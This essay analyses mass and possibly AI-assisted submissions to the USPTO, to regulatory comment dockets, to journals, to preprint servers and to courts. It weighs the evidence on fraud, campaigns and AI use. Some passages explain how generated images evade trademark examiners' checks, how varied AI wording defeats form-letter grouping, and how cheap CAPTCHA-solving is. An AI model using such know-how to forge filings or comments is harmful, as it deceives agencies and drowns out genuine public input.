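The case took almost three years. The National Law Review reported that the office first demanded an explanation in September 2022, when the potential sanctions covered over 13,000 trademarks. By February 2025, the office was proposing to reconsider about 42,000 registration decisions, according to China IP Law Update's *USPTO Show Cause Order to Cancel More Than 40,000 China-Originated Trademark Registrations*. It's unclear how much of the increase came from new filings and how much from investigators tracing old ones.

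A sanction may achieve little by itself, as the case of another Shenzhen firm, Huanyee, shows. In December 2021 the USPTO found that Huanyee had practised law without authority, given false addresses and entered other people's signatures in more than 15,000 trademark matters. The sanctions ended those proceedings and barred Huanyee from filing more, according to the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner.

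In January 2026 the office accused Huanyee again, this time over more than 19,000 submissions (Bloomberg Government, *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm*, 2026). The office alleged that the attorneys named on the submissions had not reviewed them, and that Huanyee sometimes filed at intervals of three minutes "or less" (Varona, *USPTO Seeks 'Serious Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps*, 2026). The firm had until 26 February to answer.

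Three minutes is too short for a proper legal review but long enough for a clerk to fill in a form. At that pace, 19,000 submissions would take one person 950 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A script that copies details from a spreadsheet would be faster still. The interval shows that no attorney was involved, but it is not evidence for or against the use of AI.

| Date | Action | Filings covered |
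|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Final order against Huanyee | Over 15,000 |
| September 2022 | First order in the Seller Growth case | Over 13,000 |
| August 2025 | Final order against Seller Growth | Over 52,000 |
| January 2026 | New accusations against Huanyee | Over 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Announcement of 11 orders from the previous six months | About 10,500 |

The entries in the first two rows predate ChatGPT but are on the same scale as the 2026 orders, which is the clearest evidence that bulk filing didn't need generative AI.

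Some of the 11 orders concern firms that cheated their own customers by impersonating the USPTO or inventing registration requirements and fees. The USPTO has been reporting fake web addresses for removal, and by March 2026 it had got 488 out of 643 suspended, according to its slides (USPTO, 2026).

### What AI has changed so far

The office's announcements of these sanctions don't mention generative AI, and nobody seems to have published a count of AI-made specimens or AI-written trademark applications. In its guidance on AI tools in the Federal Register (2024), the USPTO told filers to take particular care not to submit AI-generated specimens, because these don't show actual use of a mark. The guidance gave no cases of this happening.

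The lack of cases is weak evidence that AI fakes are rare, because the office finds fake photographs mainly by spotting mistakes in them. The USPTO's *Exam Guide 03-19* lists signs such as a mark that seems to float above the product and stray pixels around the lettering. Beebe and Fromer relied on similar clues. Of the 365 applications in their sample, 95 had breaks in the image and 46 had a photograph that matched one used for another brand.

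Current image generators can produce a new photograph of a shirt with the name woven into the collar. The image has no pasted edges, and a reverse image search would find no original. Repeating the 2017 study today with the same method might well produce a lower measured fraud rate, even if the real rate had doubled.

The examiners' manual has the same weakness. If the specimen itself shows no clear sign of fakery, an examiner may ask for proof of sales only "in very limited circumstances", when something else about the specimen looks suspicious. This spares honest applicants a lot of paperwork, but it also means that an applicant with a convincing fake picture will usually not be asked for further proof.

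A more convincing fake matters more to a bulk filer than a cheaper one, because editing a photograph by hand already costs very little next to a fee of almost $300. Beebe and Fromer's figures suggest what a clean image might be worth. With the $800 subsidy and a cost of $300, an application with a 24% chance of registration, the rate for visibly suspicious specimens, loses $107 on average. The 99 applications with nothing wrong but the name had a 61% chance, which would make an average profit of $185. This comparison overstates the value of a better fake if, as is likely, some of the 99 had real goods behind them.

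Today's AI agents can also find thousands of unclaimed names, build plausible shopping sites and answer an examiner's questions. Some filing firms probably already use them for this work, but no public case documents it.

Specimen fraud is largely an American problem because the Chinese and EU trademark offices do not normally require proof of use when someone applies. A squatter there needs only a name and a fee, and gains little from image generators. A rise in Chinese or European filings would therefore be very weak evidence of AI use.

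The USPTO received 408,346 trademark applications from January to July 2026, 13.5% more than in the same months of 2025 and 20% more than in 2024, according to *America is naming its AI products long before they launch* (2026), an analysis of USPTO records by GleanMark, which sells trademark research tools. Some of the growth comes from AI products needing names, as applications that mention artificial intelligence in their list of goods and services account for about a fifth of the increase since 2025. Like WIPO's count of generative AI patents, this figure doesn't identify which applicants used AI to write their applications.

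So far the office is keeping up with filings. GleanMark puts the median wait for an examiner's first letter, or first action, at 133 days, down from 251 in 2024. But a shorter wait could mean more hurried examination, a problem Frakes and Wasserman found with patents. The USPTO's March 2026 slides set a four-month target for first actions and mention continued hiring and an award tied to first actions. Nothing published so far shows whether examiners are catching fewer fakes.

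GleanMark found specimen problems in 23.2% of the letters that raised an objection in the first seven months of 2026. Most of these problems may be innocent mistakes, since applicants often send the wrong kind of picture. GleanMark does not compare the figure with earlier years because it held far fewer of the 2025 letters.

Machine-written wording won't be much use for finding fraud, because honest applicants will soon be using the USPTO's own software to write part of the form. The office plans to offer optional AI suggestions for describing marks, and examiners objected to the description in 10.8% of the letters GleanMark analysed.

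### What unused marks cost, and how to remove them

A false registration harms people who never deal with the squatter. Suppose the engineer wants to sell her bicycle lock as "Vigil" and finds that someone has already registered VIGIL for locks. She can't tell from the register whether the owner sells locks. She might pay someone to investigate, choose a worse name, or apply anyway and be refused. Trademark lawyers call unused registered marks "clutter."

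Clutter hurts small companies most. Beebe and Fromer estimated in earlier work that about three-quarters of the time Americans use an English word, someone has claimed it as a trademark. Between 1985 and 2016, the office approved for publication 67.6% of applications from one-time applicants, compared with 78.9% from repeat filers. One-time applicants are a rough stand-in for small businesses, and many things besides clutter could explain the gap.

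Registering one good ordinary word can do more damage than registering a thousand names like KXCFCYS. Few honest companies will ever want such names, so these registrations may do other applicants little harm, though examiners still have to process them.

Most unused entries on the register have nothing to do with squatting. In a pilot that began in 2012, the USPTO audited 500 registrations whose owners had just declared that they were still using their marks. In half the cases, the owner failed to show use for at least some of the listed goods. The office cancelled 16% of the registrations because the owners never replied, and narrowed another 34%. It then made the audits permanent. Since the start of fiscal year 2024, it has cancelled 902 audited registrations and trimmed another 3,527, which the office gives as 37%. Most of these owners had claimed more goods than they sold or had stopped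 selling some of them.

Until recently, the engineer would have needed a full cancellation case to remove the VIGIL registration, at a cost of about $95,000, the figure Beebe and Fromer cite. They argued for a cheaper route, and Congress created one in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, which the USPTO put into effect in December 2021.

The Act offers two procedures. Expungement removes a mark's registration for any listed goods on which the owner has never used the mark. Anyone can request expungement between three and ten years after registration. Reexamination is for marks that the owner wasn't yet using by the legally required date, which is normally the filing date if the application claimed existing use. It is available in the first five years after registration. The fee was $400 per class of goods when the procedures opened.

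In the VIGIL case, the engineer would search shops, marketplaces and the owner's website, then send the office the results with a sworn statement describing her search. If the evidence looks convincing enough, the office opens a proceeding, in which she takes no further part, and gives the owner three months to prove use. If the owner doesn't answer, the office cancels the registration for those goods, and her own application can go ahead. The office can also start a proceeding without a petition.

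These procedures had removed 86,277 goods and services from the register by March 2026, according to the slides. That total can't be compared directly with the 52,000 filings in the Seller Growth case, because a single registration may list dozens of goods. Each expungement also requires someone to research an individual mark. Sanctions are much faster per filing, since one finding about a firm's signatures can end thousands of registrations without anyone checking whether the marks were in use.

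According to the USPTO's *Administrative sanctions process*, an investigation begins when staff or customers notice a suspicious submission or pattern of behaviour. The office then checks whether the same violation affects other applications. Applicants can't easily disguise the number of filings or the repeated use of the same attorney's name by submitting a better photograph, and the office is testing software that looks for such patterns. The operation isn't large, though, and in March 2026 the unit that protects the register was hiring for three attorney positions.

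Expungement is more vulnerable to generated evidence. A squatter asked to prove use can have a model produce invoices, shipping labels and customer reviews, and the engineer has no right to question the squatter about them in that proceeding. She could still bring a full cancellation case, where she can demand documents from the owner, but she would then face the cost that the Act was meant to spare her.

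## Floods of public comments on proposed rules

Anyone can comment on a proposed US rule without paying a fee or proving who they are. More than 200 federal agencies take comments through regulations.gov, which accepts anonymous ones.

The number of public comments was rising sharply well before chatbots. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published in rule-making dockets, the public files that agencies keep for each proposed rule. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. It rose because a few controversial proposals draw enormous numbers of comments and this has been happening more often, not because agencies opened more dockets.

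### Grouping identical letters

Advocacy groups have long written form letters for supporters to send under their own names. Agencies can use software to find the copies. A typical program cuts each comment into short overlapping runs of words, counts how many runs the comment shares with others, and groups letters that share nearly all of them. Staff read one letter from the group, check what individual senders added, and answer the letter's points once in the final rule.

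The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests posting one example of an identical letter instead of every copy, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency already does this. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the agency received 121,798 comments on its recent proposal about which waters federal law protects and had posted only 2,095 of them, including 47 letters that each represented a mass campaign.

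Grouping form letters by campaign saves a lot of reading time. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, sorted about 51,000 comments on a White House proposal to give political appointees more control over federal grants. About 8,400 were form letters from 210 campaigns. Reading all 8,400 would take 420 hours at an assumed three minutes each, while reading one from each campaign would take under 11.

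Suppose the same campaigns had asked each supporter to have a chatbot write the letter. All the letters in a campaign might object that politicians would overrule scientific reviewers, but with different wording, order and anecdotes. The program would find few shared runs of words and leave thousands of letters ungrouped, and the agency would again need about 420 hours.

Software that compares meaning could regroup many of these letters, but staff would still have to check each one, because any of them might mention a cost that nobody else raised.

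Outsiders also recognize campaigns by their shared wording. Marcum and Haddad concluded that opposition to the grants proposal was overwhelmingly grassroots, since only about one in eight opposing comments was a form letter. But they also report that scientific societies gave their members custom platforms to help them write. Those members may well have been sincere. Still, counting form letters can't distinguish an organized campaign in which everyone sends a different letter from a spontaneous one.

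### The net neutrality docket and a test with a bot

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received 22 million comments, about 18 million of them fake, according to a Fast Company article that QOSHE carried as *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

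*Fake Comments*, the New York Attorney General's 2021 report on the docket, traced more than 8.5 million of the fakes to a repeal campaign that broadband companies funded. The campaign relied on lead generators, companies that collect people's details in exchange for things like gift cards and prize draws. The lead generators were supposed to ask people whether they supported repeal, but most made up the answers. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. A 19-year-old college student who supported the rules used software to send another 7.7 million comments under invented names. In 2021, New York made three of the lead generators pay more than $4 million in penalties.

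The FCC repealed the rules that December, as it had proposed in May, so the fake comments probably did not decide the outcome.

None of this required a language model, because someone with a template can swap synonyms. A letter with ten changeable phrases and five options for each has almost 10 million versions. But every version keeps the same sentences in the same order, so an analyst can detect the pattern. In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao used this method to identify about 1.3 million comments for repeal that came from one template.

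In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could remove the pattern. His paper *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* concerns Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. This was a waiver application rather than a proposed rule, but the federal government takes public comments on both. Weiss trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, on earlier comments about Medicaid. His program then submitted 1,001 comments in four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the application received. He withdrew them after the experiment.

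He also recruited 108 people online, gave them practice on easy examples, and asked them to tell his GPT-2 comments from human ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They were not officials experienced in reading comments, and they judged texts one at a time, whereas someone with the whole docket might have noticed a thousand submissions arriving from one source. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the wording of comments is unlikely to give a careful spammer away now.

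### False names, AI wording, campaigns and volume

News reports about comment floods often confuse four situations. A comment may be filed under a false identity, either an invented name or the name of a real person who never agreed to it. A real person may have used AI to word a comment they agree with. An organization may have recruited the commenters and supplied the text. And an agency may just have received a lot of comments.

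Suppose a safety agency proposes that every new bicycle lock must have an alarm. A manufacturers' association that opposes the proposal emails 100,000 cyclists. Of these, 2,000 answer a few questions, read the letter that a chatbot drafts from their answers, and send it. This organized campaign produces a high volume of AI-written comments, but every commenter is real and agrees with the letter they sent. If a contractor instead sent 2,000 handwritten letters under names from an old mailing list, that would be fraud even though no AI was used.

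The agency can disregard the forged letters and report them to the police, but it must consider the chatbot letters and reply to any significant point in them, because they are the cyclists' own comments. The campaign is also lawful, though cyclists chosen by a lobby group are a poor sample of the public.

*The Role of Large Language Models in Public Commenting* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which participants drafted comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with it got higher ratings for quality. It didn't help people understand the policy, which depended mostly on their education. So a well-argued comment is no longer good evidence that its sender understood the rule, although the argument may be just as useful to the agency.

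### The South Coast case

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater. The district estimated that the rules would eventually cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, by 6 tons a day and prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

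The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The article, which also appears on GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, says Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

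District staff had noticed odd things in the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Several messages supposedly from different people had the same CiviClick email address, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an article for the energy news site Canary Media. Staff wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the emails. (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, in Planning Magazine, gives the figure as roughly 175.) Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

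The three denials came from only five replies, a very small sample. If the five were a random draw from all the senders, the true share of forged emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people who have just learned that somebody used their name have more reason to write back than people who remember clicking a button. Without assuming a random draw, the replies show only that between 1.7% and 98.8% of the 172 emails were forged. The district said it couldn't reach a definite conclusion. According to QOSHE, a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they had sent nothing. Together, the seven denials and two confirmations are good evidence that some of the emails were forged, but not enough to say how many.

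A useful estimate would need perhaps 100 replies. At the same response rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people.

CiviClick denies sending any email without the sender's consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database, which would mean about 4% of them sent a message. That rate is believable for a list of people likely to agree. But Klink told the same magazine that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance. A contractor that has promised a number has a reason to invent the last few thousand messages if it falls short, which is roughly what the lead generators did in the net neutrality case.

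It isn't clear that AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times headline called them AI-generated, but according to the article, nobody outside the company knows how it used AI. Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Canary Media that CiviClick used no AI tools in this campaign, though it does offer them to other clients. CiviClick says its software asks supporters questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and tailors an email for them. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer doesn't believe the denial. The district never established that AI was involved. Even if the denial is true, it doesn't settle whether people consented, because a human could have forged the emails just as easily.

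The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so they would have passed if two members had switched sides. In a sponsored article promoting the campaign, Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference". District insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but the district's spokeswoman wouldn't say whether they had.

The board had many other reasons to say no. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules. The gas company had lobbied mayors, about 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the district penalized gas appliances. Board members talked about the cost to property owners and the strain on the electricity grid, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, and then voted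 7–4 to look at weaker options. Klink's campaign also focused on cost, so we can't tell from the members' stated reasons whether the emails influenced them. The emails probably helped make opposition feel overwhelming, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

### The Bay Area and Washington State

A smaller campaign reached the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator in 2025. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that the Common Sense Coalition, organized by a business group called the Bay Area Council, sent emails opposing air-quality rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten supposed senders who said they had not sent them, in a story whose headline began *‘This was forged’*. Sierra Club (2026) says elsewhere that board members received only dozens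 of these emails. Ten denials out of dozens is a much higher confirmed rate than in the South Coast case, so forgery can be a problem even when few comments arrive. It is again unknown whether AI wrote the emails.

In February 2026, the Washington State legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Members of the public can sign in "pro" or "con" before a committee hearing through an online form that collects almost no text, and legislators see the totals. More than 100,000 people appeared to have signed in against the tax, and Republicans cited the number as proof that the tax was unpopular.

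Then several prominent supporters of the tax found their names listed among its opponents. They included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill, and a union leader whose sign-in came at 4:32 a.m. Invest in Washington Now, which campaigned for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins and found 15,573 duplicates for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing (The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026)). April Berg, chair of the House Finance Committee, said an initial check had found potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries (Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026)). The House's chief clerk opened an investigation.

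The duplicates mattered less than the headlines suggested. *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), from the security blog Unmitigated Risk, analysed 123,289 sign-ins for the House hearing. Counting each name once and excluding names that appeared only in the middle of the night left about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters, still a ratio of about 10 to 1. The analysis can't rule out a large number of false names used once each, because the form doesn't check identity.

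The blog also suspects fraud on the other side, because 934 sign-ins for the tax arrived between 1 and 6 a.m. one night with no repeated names, and few of those names appeared in the daytime. The timing is strange, but the names are weaker evidence of fraud than they seem. A person needs to sign in only once, so most people who honestly signed in at night wouldn't appear in the daytime either, and 934 strangers from a state of about eight million people would rarely share a full name.

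Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) described the alleged duplicates as AI comments, and Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, called the campaign apparently the first to use an AI-backed system. No public evidence supports either description. A sign-in needs a name and a position, so there is no text for a language model to write. GeekWire reported that the form had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated submissions. But according to Unmitigated Risk, paying people to solve such puzzles costs $1 to $3 per thousand, so 22,251 would cost between $22 and $67.

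The legislature passed the tax anyway, according to The Spokesman-Review's *It’s a wrap for the 2026 Washington legislative session* (2026).

### Comments to the IRS

The best evidence of real people using AI to word their comments comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose handling of comments GAO reviewed. Most tax rules draw few comments. Of ten that GAO picked at random, half had 11 or fewer. But a 2023 proposal on reporting transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency has 44,821 posted comments, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen has 29,989.

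The hydrogen comments came from a traditional campaign in which interest groups gave their members templates. In the digital assets docket, some commenters volunteered that they had used AI, and GAO confirmed this by reading comments. IRS officials said the AI comments added to their work because a model words the same point differently for each person. Other commenters complained that AI spam would drown them out. GAO does not estimate how many comments AI wrote, and IRS officials said in January 2026 that they had no way to tell.

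Knowing which comments AI wrote might not help the officials much, because they said they must consider every unique comment whether or not AI produced it. They already have software that finds near-duplicates, and GAO found that it had helped with the digital assets docket. But they had used it on only about five proposed rules, partly because uploading the comments and setting up accounts takes so long that reading the comments by hand can be quicker.

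IRS and Treasury officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time and that the volume of comments didn't substantially change their schedule. GAO still recommended a written policy on mass comments, including those written with AI. Treasury refused, saying that its existing guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. GAO's position is stronger because the two dockets date from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots and the chatbots were worse.

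Other measurements are scarce. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments* ran filings through a commercial AI detector and found no flood yet. One filing it examined closely, from the satellite company Embratel, seems to have been written partly by people and partly by machine. The detector scored the opening sections, on matters like foreign ownership, below 4% and the whole document at 35%. The filing was still genuine, since the company plainly submitted it and stood behind its contents.

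The table sets out what investigators and journalists have established about each case.

| Case | Submissions | False identity | AI wording | Organized campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | 22 million | About 18 million | None known | Yes, for much of it |
| South Coast, 2025 | Over 20,000 | Seven denials, two confirmations | Alleged, company denies it | Yes |
| Bay Area, 2025 | Dozens | Ten denials | Unknown | Yes |
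| Washington State, 2026 | Over 100,000 | Over 100 reported | No text needed | Unknown |
| IRS, digital assets | 44,821 | None reported | Some commenters said so | Unknown |
| IRS, clean hydrogen | 29,989 | None reported | None reported | Yes |

So far, false identities and AI-written text have turned up in separate cases. Nobody has publicly documented what people fear most, a real docket with thousands of AI-written comments under false names, and the closest example is Weiss's experiment.

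### Why numbers count when comments are not votes

The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind notice and comment, doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get, as Marcum and Paine point out. The people who comment also aren't a fair sample of the public. Even if all 20,000 South Coast emails were genuine, they would represent about one resident in 850. Klink said CiviClick had known which local people would respond to its message, so the count measured how well the campaign chose its targets.

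Officials still pay attention to the number of comments, sometimes with good reason. A full inbox gives the South Coast board's elected and appointed members an easy way to estimate how much trouble a decision will cause them. The number also makes a good headline. A big response can be a sign that opponents have the energy to keep fighting in court or in Congress. In 2025 Congress cancelled one of the IRS's rules on digital assets, though nobody has shown that the comments contributed.

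Those headline numbers have been less reliable than most readers knew. Until September 2026, regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file how many people the submission represented, and added the answer to the docket's public total. In July, Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) described a test in which a single submission claimed to represent 999,999 people. The total for that docket, a notice about managing public land, rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

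Newspapers had reported 500,000 comments on the White House grants proposal, but the true figure was probably closer to the 164,654 that the government had posted by October. The government removed the question on 4 September without correcting the old totals. The site still lists 656,575 comments on a maintenance order for one model of Airbus aircraft, but only four are visible. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that figure, but they can't think of another explanation.

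One reader of the July post disagreed with removing the feature. He had checked attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 people, and found that established organizations didn't exaggerate, because they don't want agencies to catch them lying. He argued that these organizations should be able to upload their supporters' comments in bulk. Otherwise, he said, they will tell a million people to submit separately, and officials will have more work and lose more comments. Chatbots strengthen his case, since those million submissions may now all be worded differently.

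Officials who can't tell which comments are real may start to discount all of them, including those from residents with real objections. Plummer, who wants regulators to investigate CiviClick, told Planning Magazine that every AI comment makes the others less credible, and that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part. Local officials in Ohio and elsewhere were facing seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in August 2026, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

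## Journals, preprint servers and courts

Patent offices and agencies rarely know which submissions a machine wrote or how much time the extra ones take. Researchers have measured both more closely in three other places where people have to read submissions: academic journals, preprint servers (websites where scientists post papers before peer review) and courts.

### One journal's submissions

The management journal *Organization Science* set up a task force to study how AI was affecting it. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the abstracts of all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. The paper reports that submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT came out.

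The 42% figure compares January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025. The paper describes the first period as before ChatGPT, but about half of it falls after the launch in November 2022. If submissions had already begun to climb in 2023, the figure understates the change. But submissions were also growing before ChatGPT, so some of the rise might have happened without it.

The task force attributes nearly all of the increase to AI, because submissions with little or no AI text fell while every other group grew. The counts alone don't establish this, because when an author who would have submitted anyway has a chatbot write the abstract, the paper moves from one group to another without adding to the total.

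The table covers the 4,715 papers that arrived after ChatGPT's release. Its last column leaves out papers that had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise. Those papers were more common in the top group.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without outside review | Invited to revise, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 12.4% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 14.2% |
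| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 6.0% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.5% |

The journal handled about 28 papers in the top group for each one it invited back, compared with eight in the lowest group. Most papers in the top group never reached outside reviewers, so the extra work fell on editors. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. It could expand this quickly because its editors are volunteers.

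AI text seems to be more a sign of a weak paper than a cause of its weakness. When the task force compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI scores and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant.

The task force also examined authors' incentives to submit. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools published more in those journals after the ranking began in 2005. After ChatGPT came out, these schools' submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 1.2 papers a year more than those of similar schools that had responded less to the ranking. All of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. Similarly, China's trademark subsidies rewarded each registration, which encouraged filing long before AI made it easier. The measure of incentives at business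 schools is rough, though, and the estimate shrinks by a third when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded.

### Do authors who use AI write more?

The most widely cited estimate of how AI use affects authors' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect machine-assisted ones, they had a model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with the originals. They counted an author as having adopted AI from the first paper their detector flagged, then compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors whose papers were never flagged.

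Authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv (which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN. The smallest gain was 23.7%, for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted on arXiv. The largest was 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who posted on bioRxiv. This fits the idea that AI most helps authors who find writing in English hardest.

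Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dates AI adoption. Suppose a researcher never uses AI and posts papers at random, averaging two a month, and the detector wrongly flags one paper in five. Months before the first flag contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to be months with few papers and average 1.6. Months after the first flag average two. The researcher therefore appears 25% more productive after the first flag, although nothing has changed.

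Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found a rise of about 43% when they used the AI detector to flag papers. The rise was still about 35% when they flagged papers at random, and about 45% when they flagged any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find".

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledge the flaw but argue that it explains only part of the rise. They used researchers' 2023 papers to identify those who had adopted AI, then compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which avoids the depressed month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no effect. A stricter comparison, whose control group included authors who adopted AI later, gave about 7%. A range of 7 to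 25% is therefore a safer reading than 24 to 89%. As Kusumegi and colleagues say, neither comparison shows that AI caused the increase, because researchers who were about to write more may also have been more eager to try it.

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted submissions instead of using AI-text detectors. Outside computer science, arXiv grew by 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to its long-run rate, so chatbots had no visible effect there in their first three years. Authors who adopted chatbots could still be posting modestly more papers. If a tenth of authors post 20% more papers, the total rises by only 2%.

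From December 2025, arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17% above trend. The increase began two to four months after the release of models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In under four hours, one of these models did most of the analysis for Contaldi's own paper and wrote the first draft. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, shortly before arXiv limited how many papers each person may submit.

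Most of the growth in mathematics papers came from more people writing them, as in Australia's provisional patent filings. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, accounting for two-thirds of the increase, and single-author papers nearly tripled. In particle physics, theory papers grew by 21.6% in the first nine months of 2026, up from 4.3% a year earlier, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. This difference supports Contaldi's explanation, because AI agents can complete calculations but can't run particle accelerators.

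One survey is evidence against this, since mathematicians were the least likely of the scientists it covered to use a popular AI coding agent. Contaldi replies that the important factor is how well the tools do a field's main work. The survey also covered only one product, so it gives little information about how many mathematicians use other models.

### Suing without a lawyer

Federal courts in the United States can't stop accepting lawsuits when they get busy. For two decades, about 11% of civil plaintiffs outside prison represented themselves, and the share barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis. But it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which used records of more than 4.5 million cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%, in about 2.8 million filings.

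If the number of suits with lawyers stayed level, the rise from 11% to 16.8% in the share filed without lawyers means about 60% more of those suits. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives counts of 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May. If the 2026 count starts in January, the full-year total would be about 70,000 at the same pace. If it follows the courts' fiscal year, which starts in October, the total would be about 44,000, only slightly more than in 2025.

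Shah and Levy also counted entries in court dockets, the running lists of motions, responses, orders and hearings in each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented suits were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Since there were 60% more suits, each must have produced roughly 60% more entries. Both factors of the examination load, the number of cases and the work per case, therefore grew. Nobody has yet measured this at a patent office. Cases weren't ending any sooner, and their outcomes changed little.

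Shah and Levy's evidence that AI caused the rise in pro se filings is indirect, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They call their study descriptive, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that it can't prove AI caused the rise. Still, the increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to tell a clear story, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. Pangram also found AI text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The sample had 200 complaints for each year, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, so the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 23%. Together, this evidence makes AI the most likely cause of much of the increase.

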